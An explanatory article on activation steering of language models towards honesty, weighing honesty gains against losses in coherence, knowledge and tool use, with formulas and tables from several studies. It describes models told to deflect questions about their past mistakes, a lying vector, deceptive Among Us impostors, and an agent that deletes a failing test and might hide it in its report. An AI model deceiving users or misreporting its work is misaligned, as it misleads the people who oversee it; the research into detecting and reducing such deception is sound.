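# What honesty steering costs a language-model agent over long tasks: coherence, reasoning and tool use

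## What honesty steering and agent episodes are

Honesty steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. An engineer with access to the model's internals adds a chosen direction to its activations, the numbers it computes between input text and output text, so that its output more faithfully reports what the model internally represents as true. The method takes little compute and is reversible. But it also disturbs whatever else the model computes from those activations, which can damage its fluency, reasoning and use of software tools. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, acting on the results of each. Slight damage may go unnoticed in a single answer, but an agent has to build on its own earlier output, even when that output is damaged.

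### Building and adding a steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. An experimenter can add something to the vector in the same way, and the later layers will process the altered vector like any other.

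Steering a model towards honesty requires a direction that represents honesty, which researchers usually find by contrasting honest and dishonest answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 scenarios in which the model made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each user twice, under standing instructions that differed only in the last line, which told it either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers recorded the residual stream at a given layer and averaged it over the tokens of each answer. This gave them 50 honest points and 50 dishonest points in a space of several thousand dimensions.

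The simplest steering vector is the difference of means, the average honest point minus the average dishonest one:

v = mean(h, honest) − mean(h, dishonest)

Herbster and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression, a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation h came from an honest answer:

P(honest | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training picks the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups. The weight vector w points in the direction along which the estimated probability of honesty rises fastest, so it can serve as a steering direction. In practice w lay close to the difference of means at every layer, so the two methods give nearly the same direction, but the classifier also supplies a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral,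 Winkels and Basart (2025) instead took the differences between paired honest and dishonest prompts at the last token and used principal component analysis to extract their main axis.

With a vector in hand, the intervention is one line of arithmetic at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength of steering. At zero nothing changes, and a negative value pushes the model towards dishonesty. The effect of a given α also depends on the length of v, which differs between studies. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the whole gap between the average honest and the average dishonest answer. Góral and colleagues multiplied a principal axis by α, and the length of that axis is unrelated to the gap, so coefficients from the two papers can't be compared directly.

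Fixed-coefficient steering adds the same αv to every steered token, regardless of the model's state. Gated steering adds the vector only where a test on the activations or the input indicates that it is needed. The gated methods of Herbster and colleagues use the classifier's boundary for this test and do not steer a token if its activation already lies on the honest side.

A study must also choose which tokens to steer. All-token steering applies the rule to both the prompt and the response the model generates. Response-token steering applies it only to the response, so the instructions and the question pass through unaltered. The difference probably matters less for a one-line question than for a prompt with source files and error messages that the model must read exactly. A study's operating point is the layer, coefficient and token positions it uses for its main tests.

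### Early work

The method took shape in 2023, when Turner and colleagues changed models' behaviour by adding contrastive vectors to their activations. In the same year Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes (small classifiers trained on activations) to choose which components of the model to intervene on. Zou and colleagues controlled a range of safety-relevant behaviours with what they called representation engineering, and in 2024 Rimsky and colleagues formalised the extraction of vectors from contrasting pairs as contrastive activation addition. A forum post from the summer of 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, had already applied much the same method to sycophancy, a problem close to dishonesty. It used 5,000 pairs of texts in which the answer either agreed or disagreed with a user's stated opinion, and averaged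 the differences in the residual stream at layer 29 of Llama-2-7b, a 32-layer model. Subtracting the resulting "sycophancy" vector improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and adding it made them worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck with the vector added, and that you will break the mirror with it subtracted. One commenter wondered whether any random vector might shift a model from the popular answer to the literal one. Comparing the results with those from a matched-norm random vector, a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, would settle this.

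### Telling honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA has a more basic drawback as a test of honesty. It scores whether answers are correct, and a model that does not know the answer can be wrong without being dishonest. According to the forum post, Llama-2-7b got some of the questions wrong every time because it did not know the answer.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates accuracy from honesty. They define accuracy as agreement between a model's belief and the truth, and honesty as agreement between its statement and its belief. By "belief" they mean the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

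Each of the 1,500 examples uses a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The model first receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. It then gets the same question three times in neutral form, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares them. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts the belief it expressed without pressure, the example counts as a lie. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. The automatic procedure agreed with the experimenters' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples.

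Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, but the result shows that a gain in accuracy can't be treated as a gain in honesty.

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, not omissions or evasive replies. Herbster and colleagues, in their own scenarios about past mistakes, counted leaving out the mistake as dishonest. A steered model that rambles without committing to an answer would look more honest under MASK's scoring, which is one good reason to measure how steering affects the rest of a model's output.

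Steering with an honesty vector has had mixed results on MASK. Góral and colleagues steered seven small open-weight models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, at a single layer. Honesty scores rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two Qwen models. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 18.9 to 40.7. Steering many layers at once, most strongly in the middle ones, raised the score in all seven models, though Mistral still did better with single-layer steering. Herbster and colleagues used gated steering to raise the score of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. All these figures come from single answers.

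### An agent episode, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that running an agent means combining a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages the loop between them. An agent episode is one task carried out this way.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The scaffold places the instructions, a description of the available tools and the task itself in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes. The model writes some reasoning, for example that the fault is probably in the function that reads dates. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments in a strict format, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the command and adds the tool's reply, the contents of the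 file, to the context. The model reads the reply, reasons again and makes its next call. The episode ends when the model submits its work or runs out of tokens or time. It often closes with a report of what the agent did. Honesty is clearly desirable in this report, which should disclose, for example, that the agent deleted the failing test instead of repairing the program.

Such steps depend on one another. METR's example of a task that takes hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

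The model implements that dependence through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. At every layer, the model computes two vectors from each token's residual stream, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the content they take from it. The software stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Above the steered layer, a steered token's keys and values come from an altered residual stream, so the cache reflects the steering as well as the text.

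Steering can worsen an agent's coherence, reasoning and tool use. Coherence is how fluent, well ordered and relevant the text is, and researchers usually have another model score it. Herbster and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, grade fluency, structure and grammar from 0 to 100. They accepted only steering settings that kept coherence to at least 90% of the unsteered model's score under honest instructions.

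Such a score is weak evidence of reasoning quality, meaning whether the model's inferences are sound and lead to the right answer. A grammatical paragraph can still contain a reasoning error, so measuring reasoning requires problems with known solutions. Tool use is stricter still, because the agent has to choose the right tool, fill in the right arguments, produce the required format and interpret the reply correctly. A stray bracket that a human reader would skip over in an essay can make a tool call fail.

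### Long tasks and short tests

The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. METR measures it by the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025. By May 2026, METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on the original chart. The update of November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

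These hours measure a task's difficulty, not the agent's running time; METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each doubling in task length also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Horizons of an hour or more are above that plateau, though Fithian advises checking again as benchmarks add longer tasks. Progress is also uneven, and models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, Newsroom America reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

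Research on steering usually involves much shorter interactions. Herbster and colleagues write that "nearly all steering evaluations use single-turn prompts". Their own multi-turn tests ran to five turns for honesty and ten for a compassion vector, in conversations without tools. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not offer for their closed models, so outside researchers use open-weight models, most of them far smaller than those at the top of METR's chart.

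The closest that work comes to an agent task is the game Among Us, in which language-model players called impostors deceive the rest of the crew to win. When Herbster and colleagues used a gated method to steer only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95%. But impostors also lose when they play incoherently, so the win rate alone cannot show whether steering made them honest or impaired their play.

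## How steering strength changes what a model writes

Steering can make an agent more honest or merely incoherent, depending largely on its strength. Very weak steering changes almost nothing, while very strong steering makes the model repeat a few words whatever the question. Between these extremes, there is usually a range of steering coefficients that change the behaviour but keep the text readable. Most research on this range concerns vectors for other traits, such as joy, humour or deception, and the experiments score single answers rather than conversations or agent episodes. Honesty vectors are applied with the same arithmetic, but their side effects may be larger or smaller.

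### How far a push turns the residual stream

The effect of a coefficient depends on how long the added vector αv is compared with the residual-stream vector h that it joins. This is because a transformer normalises the residual stream before each block of computation. In a common version, called RMSNorm, the rule is

LN(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ

Here d is the number of entries in h, ‖h‖ is its length, and γ contains one learned weight for each entry. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the length, so the next block responds only to the direction of h, and steering acts by changing that direction.

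Suppose the state h has length 100 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length ℓ turns the state by an angle whose tangent is ℓ/100. A length of 20 turns it by about 11 degrees, 50 by 27 degrees and 100 by 45 degrees. After normalisation, the original content keeps 98%, 89% and 71% of its former size. At 45 degrees, later layers can still use what the model was computing, but that signal is weaker and is accompanied by an equally large component that carries no information about the current token. Real steering vectors are not exactly at right angles to the state, and states differ in length from token to token, so one coefficient produces a range of angles.

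The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a given coefficient pushed harder at layers where the activations were longer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, their length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients pushed roughly 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. If the push grew in proportion to the activations, steering turned them by nearly the same angle at both layers, so the angle can't fully explain the incoherence. The results also fit the possibility that steering does more damage closer to the output.

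### From the coefficient to the next token

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how a model's next-token probabilities change as the steering strength α grows. To get exact results, they replaced the transformer with a much simpler model that has no layers or attention. It stores one freely adjustable vector for each context and uses a matrix to turn that vector into a score for every token. They assume that the trained model's probabilities exactly match those in the data and that the steering vector is a difference of means.

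They also assume that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely when its concept matches the context's. They concede that this is unrealistic because abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. Honesty clearly has no such set, because the same word can appear in a true report and a false one.

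Under these assumptions the steered probability of a token z is

p_α(z) = p₀(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where p₀ is the unsteered probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the token's log-odds: its average log-probability in contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting ones. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the division makes the results add up to 1 again.

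Suppose an agent has deleted a failing test and has written "The failing test is now" in its report. Suppose also that the next word can only be "deleted" (probability 2%, M = 2), "removed" (18%, M = 1) or "fixed" (80%, M = 0). The first two are honest.

| α | "deleted" | "removed" | "fixed" | Honest total | Cross-entropy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 56% | 44% | 0.14 |
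| 2 | 34% | 41% | 25% | 75% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 94% | 1.86 |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 99% | 3.37 |

"Removed" is an honest word, yet its probability rises and then falls. The slope of the curve explains why:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average of M under p_α)

A token gains probability as long as its log-odds exceed the current average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average climbs. "Removed" peaks at α ≈ 1.84, where the average reaches its log-odds of 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way as α increases, except for tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds. They also proved that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. This leaves a range of α in which the model favours the target concept but can still produce a variety of words. The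 position of the peaks depends on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt.

The probability of the concept as a whole behaves more simply. In the table the honest total climbs steeply and then levels off. The general formula for the change in a concept C, averaged over its tokens, is

Δp(C | α) = (1 / 2|C|) · [tanh((ν(α) + r)/2) − r′]

where |C| is the number of tokens in the concept, r and r′ are constants set by the unsteered model, and ν(α) is zero at α = 0. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For the target concept, ν increases with α, so the concept's probability always rises, though with diminishing returns: going from α = 3 to α = 4 gains only five points in the example and leaves the model almost no choice of words. For a concept that contains none of the extreme tokens, the formula sends the probability to zero under strong steering in either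 direction, although the paper's prose describes it as returning to its unsteered value.

### Why the cost starts small

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model's probabilities fit a text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so it is high when the model gave those tokens little probability. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that steering raises it by

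ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the model's unsteered next-token probabilities, averaged across contexts. There is no term in plain α, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the lowest point of the cross-entropy curve, where the slope is zero in every direction.

Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the cost. In the example, V is about 0.21, and the cost is 0.0011 at α = 0.1 and 0.0045 at α = 0.2. The benefit only roughly doubles for small coefficients, with the honest total rising by 1.8 percentage points at α = 0.1 and by 3.8 points at α = 0.2. This is a good reason to expect weak steering to have a low cost, but not to assume the same of stronger steering. As long as the quadratic rule holds, a coefficient ten times as large has a hundred times the cost.

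The rule holds only when α is near zero. Further from zero, the performance loss in the simplified model approaches a straight line and rises without limit. In a real transformer it levels off because of normalisation. Every block after the steered layer receives a normalised input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however large α becomes. The steering term αv keeps growing with α and eventually dominates the residual stream. The final normalisation removes the vector's length and leaves only the direction of v, so the token scores approach LN(v)Wᵀ, where W is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores.

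In the limit of strong steering, a model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Its cross-entropy stops rising only because there is no information from the prompt left to lose. Adding an orthogonal steering vector of length 1,000 to a state of length 100 already turns the state by 84 degrees, leaving the original content about a tenth as large as the new state.

### How the predictions compare with measurements

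Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and on twelve concepts, including lying. Most of the tokens they tracked followed the predicted bump, although steering early layers favoured tokens less related to the concept. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a coefficient of zero and flat at large coefficients. Herbster and colleagues also found that cross-entropy rose at higher fixed coefficients when they steered Qwen3.6-27B with an honesty vector.

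The S-shaped concept curve appeared less consistently, though still more often than not, and it was messier for lying than for easier concepts such as joy. In some runs, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely words under the lying vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". This suggests that a vector meant to produce lies can produce words about lying instead when the coefficient is large, and an honesty vector might fail in the same way.

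Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured the trade-off for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits and personality traits to deception and impressions of Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 and added it with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

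Trait scores rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the largest coefficients. A few formatting traits kept improving with stronger steering. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower than personas and formatting, and faded at smaller coefficients. The size of the gap between the positive and negative activations did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.045), so the vector's length was no help in choosing a coefficient. More training examples seemed to help. For a vegan persona, vectors built from larger datasets could be applied at higher coefficients before quality collapsed.

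The falling trait scores seem to contradict the theory, in which stronger steering only ever increases the target concept. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge model to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. An answer that repeats "happiness" forty times would pass that test but score poorly on a rubric for whether a response shows a joyful character. The stricter standard is clearly the relevant one for honesty, since an agent's report has to be both truthful and intelligible.

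Bas and Novak also did not see the flat start expected if damage grows with the square of steering strength. If they left their vectors at their natural length, even a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the whole gap between the two averages, so their range may begin where the flat part ends. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steered a model towards seven kinds of question, did find a flat start. For five of the seven, the target behaviour increased while fluency stayed high, and fluency fell only at large α.

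The steering strength at which coherence collapses depends on the set-up. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B's mean coherence was 26 out of 100 at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. That experiment added vectors at each of the first 16 layers, so their effects accumulated.

Cross-entropy is also an imperfect measure of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict the loss of coherence in steered models, so a model could pass conventional benchmarks and still write incoherent text. Coherence also collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. The quadratic formula can't explain this difference because it predicts the same degradation for α and −α.

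*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers another explanation of the damage. It proposes that training confines a model's activations to a curved surface within the much larger space of possible vectors, and that the later layers work properly only near that surface. Steering moves activations along a straight line, which eventually takes them off the surface, and the model's abilities decline with distance from it. Curves built on this assumption fitted the measured effects of steering strength well, but that is weak evidence for the surface, because other mechanisms could produce curves of the same shape. Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't account for this kind of failure, because their simplified model has no later layers that could fail on unfamiliar input.

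### Steering compared with prompting

An alternative to steering is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Bas and Novak found that steering a model worked slightly better than prompting it for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which require factual knowledge. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average covers all trials, and if these include the highest coefficients, where coherence was close to zero, it overstates how much coherence is lost at a well-chosen coefficient.

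Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested whether steered models could still answer exam questions. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into many features, and adjusts the features that distinguish texts with the desired behaviour from texts without it. They tried 14 behaviours, such as being funny, empathetic or misleading, on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini scored that reasoning for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

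| Model and method | Accuracy | Coherence (1–5) | Behaviour (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no intervention | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, no intervention | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
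| Llama 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Compared with prompting, steering reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger one. The worst case was a request to be educational, which cut the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the loss came from formatting errors, because an answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong, much as an agent's malformed tool call fails.

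Less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so coherence scores leave much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

The comparison somewhat favours prompting. On the 70B model, prompting barely changed the behaviour score, so it was unlikely to do much harm. Sprejer and colleagues also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with much less harm, as the theory suggests, and the default may have steered the smaller model more strongly than the larger one.

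Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, avoided this problem by tracing the trade-off across a range of strengths. Their comparison is the broadest recent one, covering 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They steered towards 500 concepts and tracked eleven side effects, among them fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger in the output. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on average. That average weighted the eleven measures equally, but other weightings rarely changed the result. It held in more than 99% of draws when the weights were drawn uniformly at random. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it held in 89% of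 draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

Interventions learned by gradient training usually did better than directions computed from averages. The best learned method, which varies its strength from token to token, raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, while the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Difference of means, the method closest to most honesty vectors, did much worse. On a set of English prompts, it raised concept expression by 0.46 points and lowered relevance by 0.38, whereas prompting raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. With the same coefficient, difference of means lowered relevance by 0.67 on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. How much a coefficient harms the output therefore depends on the input as well as the model.

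Yang and colleagues scored methods on whether their answers mentioned a concept, even out of place. Prompting is naturally good at getting a model to mention a concept, but it may have less of an advantage at stopping a model from deceiving. The link between steering strength and side effects probably does apply to honesty.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tasks, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their theory that steering always degrades overall performance. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of steering on the 2B model, some of the gains on MMLU vanished or turned into losses. This would happen if the effect on the score had a term linear in steering strength, which would help in one direction and hurt in the other. The theory rules out a linear term only for the cross-entropy of a perfectly trained model on its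 own training data, and MMLU uses a different measure and different data. Steering could therefore slightly improve a benchmark score, but the improvement may reflect overlap between the steered concept and the questions.

### Long outputs

The theory describes one next-token prediction at a time, in a context that steering has not affected. The cross-entropy tests are similar, because the steered model predicts each word of a web page it did not write. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for later tokens, so a strange word at position 50 can affect everything after it. Neither the quadratic formula nor the limit at large α describes whether the model recovers.

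Small risks per token also add up. If steering gave each token an independent 0.1% chance of derailing the text, 12% of answers would go wrong within 128 tokens and 63% within 1,000. Yang and colleagues cut off the answers they scored for fluency and relevance at 128 tokens. Their mathematics and instruction-following tests allowed up to 1,024, which is still short compared with an agent episode of dozens of steps. Real errors are not independent, since a model may correct a slip or build on it. The true failure rate over longer texts could therefore be higher or lower than this calculation suggests, and it cannot be determined from short answers alone.

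## What honesty steering costs in fluency, knowledge and reasoning

Herbster and colleagues provide the fullest measurements of how an honesty vector affects the rest of a model's output. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B in single answers and scored honesty, coherence, knowledge and general helpfulness. Fixed-coefficient steering made the Llama model far more honest but lowered its exam score by about 13 points, while the gentler of their two gated methods lowered it by about 3. There is much less evidence on multi-step reasoning, and nearly all of it comes from vectors for other behaviours.

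### Three ways to apply one honesty vector

All three of Herbster and colleagues' methods push along the same direction v̂, the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1. The projection ρ = h · v̂ measures how far an activation h lies along that direction. Honest answers tend to have higher projections than dishonest ones, and the classifier supplies a boundary m between them.

Fixed-coefficient steering, which the paper abbreviates to SwFC, ignores the boundary:

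h′ = h + αv

At α = 4, it moves every token by four times the gap between the average honest and dishonest answers.

Steer-to-target-projection (StTP) moves every token below the boundary to the same projection s and leaves the others alone:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Here μ⁺ is the average projection of the honest training answers and σ⁺ is the standard deviation of those projections, so α is the number of standard deviations beyond the honest average.

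Steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP) also leaves tokens above the boundary alone, but its push depends on how far below the boundary a token lies:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

At α = 1, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it started below it, and at α = 4, it ends up seven times as far above.

An invented example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose the boundary is at 0, dishonest answers average −5, honest answers average +5, and the honest standard deviation is 1. With the coefficients that Herbster and colleagues used on Llama, three tokens would end up here:

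| Projection before steering | Fixed coefficient, α = 4 | StTP, α = 36 | StMP, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (typical dishonest answer) | 35 | 41 | 35 |
| −0.5 (just below the boundary) | 39.5 | 41 | 3.5 |
| +5 (typical honest answer) | 45 | 5 | 5 |

All three methods push a clearly dishonest token far past the honest average. A token just below the boundary gets almost the full push from StTP but only a small one from StMP. An α of 36 puts the target well beyond any typical honest answer, but it is less extreme than it sounds because σ⁺ describes averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens do.

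### Honesty gained and knowledge lost

Herbster and colleagues tested the vector on 112 scenarios that were not among the 50 used to create it. In each scenario, the model had instructions to deflect questions about its past mistake. A judge model compared the answer with a record of what the model should have disclosed and scored the answer's honesty from 0 to 100. A score below 15 means confident deception, 60 to 75 means partial disclosure, and 90 or more means full disclosure.

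Herbster and colleagues tried every layer with a range of coefficients and picked the setting that made the model most honest while meeting their 90% coherence requirement. On Llama, all three methods worked best at layer 26. The researchers then ran MASK and MMLU at the same settings.

| Llama-3.3-70B, all-token steering | Honesty | Coherence | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
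| No steering, honest instructions | 93 | 95 | – | – |
| No steering, instructions to deflect | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| No steering, benchmark's own prompts | – | – | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed coefficient, α = 4 | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| StTP, α = 36 | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| StMP, α = 4 | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Fixed-coefficient steering and StTP closed about three quarters of the gap between deflecting and honest answers, and StMP closed a little over half. StTP reduced knowledge much more than StMP did. It raised the share of wrong exam answers from 18% to 34%, while StMP raised it to 21%.

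Fixed-coefficient steering and StMP both scored 89 for coherence, but their MMLU scores were about 10 points apart. This is partly because the judge scored coherence on answers about past mistakes, while MMLU questions cover subjects such as law and chemistry. Researchers who check coherence only on their honesty test could therefore choose a setting that badly damages performance on other tasks.

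The loss was even larger on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the steered model's answers to everyday requests with the unsteered model's. A win rate of 50% means no loss. StMP won about 42% of the comparisons, but fixed-coefficient steering and StTP won only about 9% each. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to 80 conversational questions on a scale from 1 to 10, StMP again stayed close to the unsteered model and StTP fell below it.

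A model can gain points on MASK by rambling or evading the question, so these losses also affect how meaningful the MASK scores are. StMP's result is the most convincing because it raised the MASK score by 22 points with little damage elsewhere. StTP gained 6 more points on MASK than StMP but lost 13 more on MMLU. All three methods improved MASK scores most where the model knew the relevant fact or had it in the prompt, and less on questions about statistics.

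The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed-coefficient steering, because Herbster and colleagues chose each operating point for honesty and coherence, without regard to exam scores. A lower coefficient would probably have preserved more knowledge but made the model less honest. Even weak fixed-coefficient steering can worsen a model's responses, though. When they steered Llama away from toxic language, its AlpacaEval win rate had fallen to 37% at α = 1 and to 6% at α = 3.

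The honesty vector also did more damage than a compassion vector that Herbster and colleagues built in the same way. With the compassion vector, Llama lost about 7 MMLU points under fixed-coefficient steering, 4 under StTP and almost none under StMP. The fixed coefficient for compassion was only 2, which may explain part of the difference between the two vectors. The StTP result has another explanation, which is where ordinary text lies relative to the honesty boundary.

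### When ordinary text looks dishonest

The classifier learned its honesty boundary from answers that admit a mistake and answers that deflect. Its training included no neutral answers, such as a reply to a chemistry question. Herbster and colleagues found that on Llama, tokens from neutral answers project near or below the boundary. StTP treats the ones below it as dishonest and moves them all the way to its target, although they need no correction.

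In the invented example, StTP pushes a neutral token at −0.5 by 41.5 units and StMP pushes it by 4, so StMP can use the same boundary and lose only 3 exam points. Both methods have a gate, but the gate protects neutral text only if the text lies on the honest side of the boundary or the push near the boundary is small.

Qwen3.6-27B did not have this problem. StTP stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered MMLU score under honesty steering, which suggests that most neutral text lies on the honest side of that model's boundary. The gains in honesty were also different:

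| Qwen3.6-27B, all-token steering | Honesty | Coherence | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, instructions to deflect | 31 | 94 | – |
| No steering, benchmark's own prompts | – | – | 63.2% |
| Fixed coefficient, α = 5 | 80 | 93 | 78.8% |
| StTP, α = 36 | 66 | 92 | 78.4% |
| StMP, α = 4 | 54 | 93 | 76.0% |

Fixed-coefficient steering produced the most honest answers on Qwen and kept them coherent. The two gated methods scored almost as high on MASK and stayed within about 2.5 MMLU points of the unsteered model. StTP is therefore a good choice on one model and a poor one on the other, and the reason would not be visible in coherence scores.

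Where neutral text falls relative to the boundary probably matters even more for an agent, because most of an episode consists of file contents, commands and tool replies, which are neither honest nor dishonest. An engineer could run a sample of such text through the unsteered model and count how many tokens project below the boundary. If most do, StTP would alter nearly every token and behave much like fixed-coefficient steering.

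### Steering the instruction or only the answer

Steering only the response tokens caused slightly less incoherence on Llama but produced far less honesty on both models.

| Honesty score | Llama, all tokens | Llama, response tokens | Qwen, all tokens | Qwen, response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 38 | 80 | 45 |
| StTP | 77 | 42 | 66 | 47 |
| StMP | 62 | 42 | 54 | 39 |

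Without steering, the scores were 24 on Llama and 31 on Qwen. On Llama, fixed-coefficient steering closed 74% of the gap between the unsteered score and the score with honest instructions when applied to all tokens, and 20% when applied only to the response.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts writing. This is plausible, because steering alters the KV cache through which the model attends to the instruction as it writes. But all-token steering also changes the rest of the prompt, including the user's question, so the large gap doesn't prove that weakening the instruction causes the effect. Steering only the instruction to deflect would test the idea directly.

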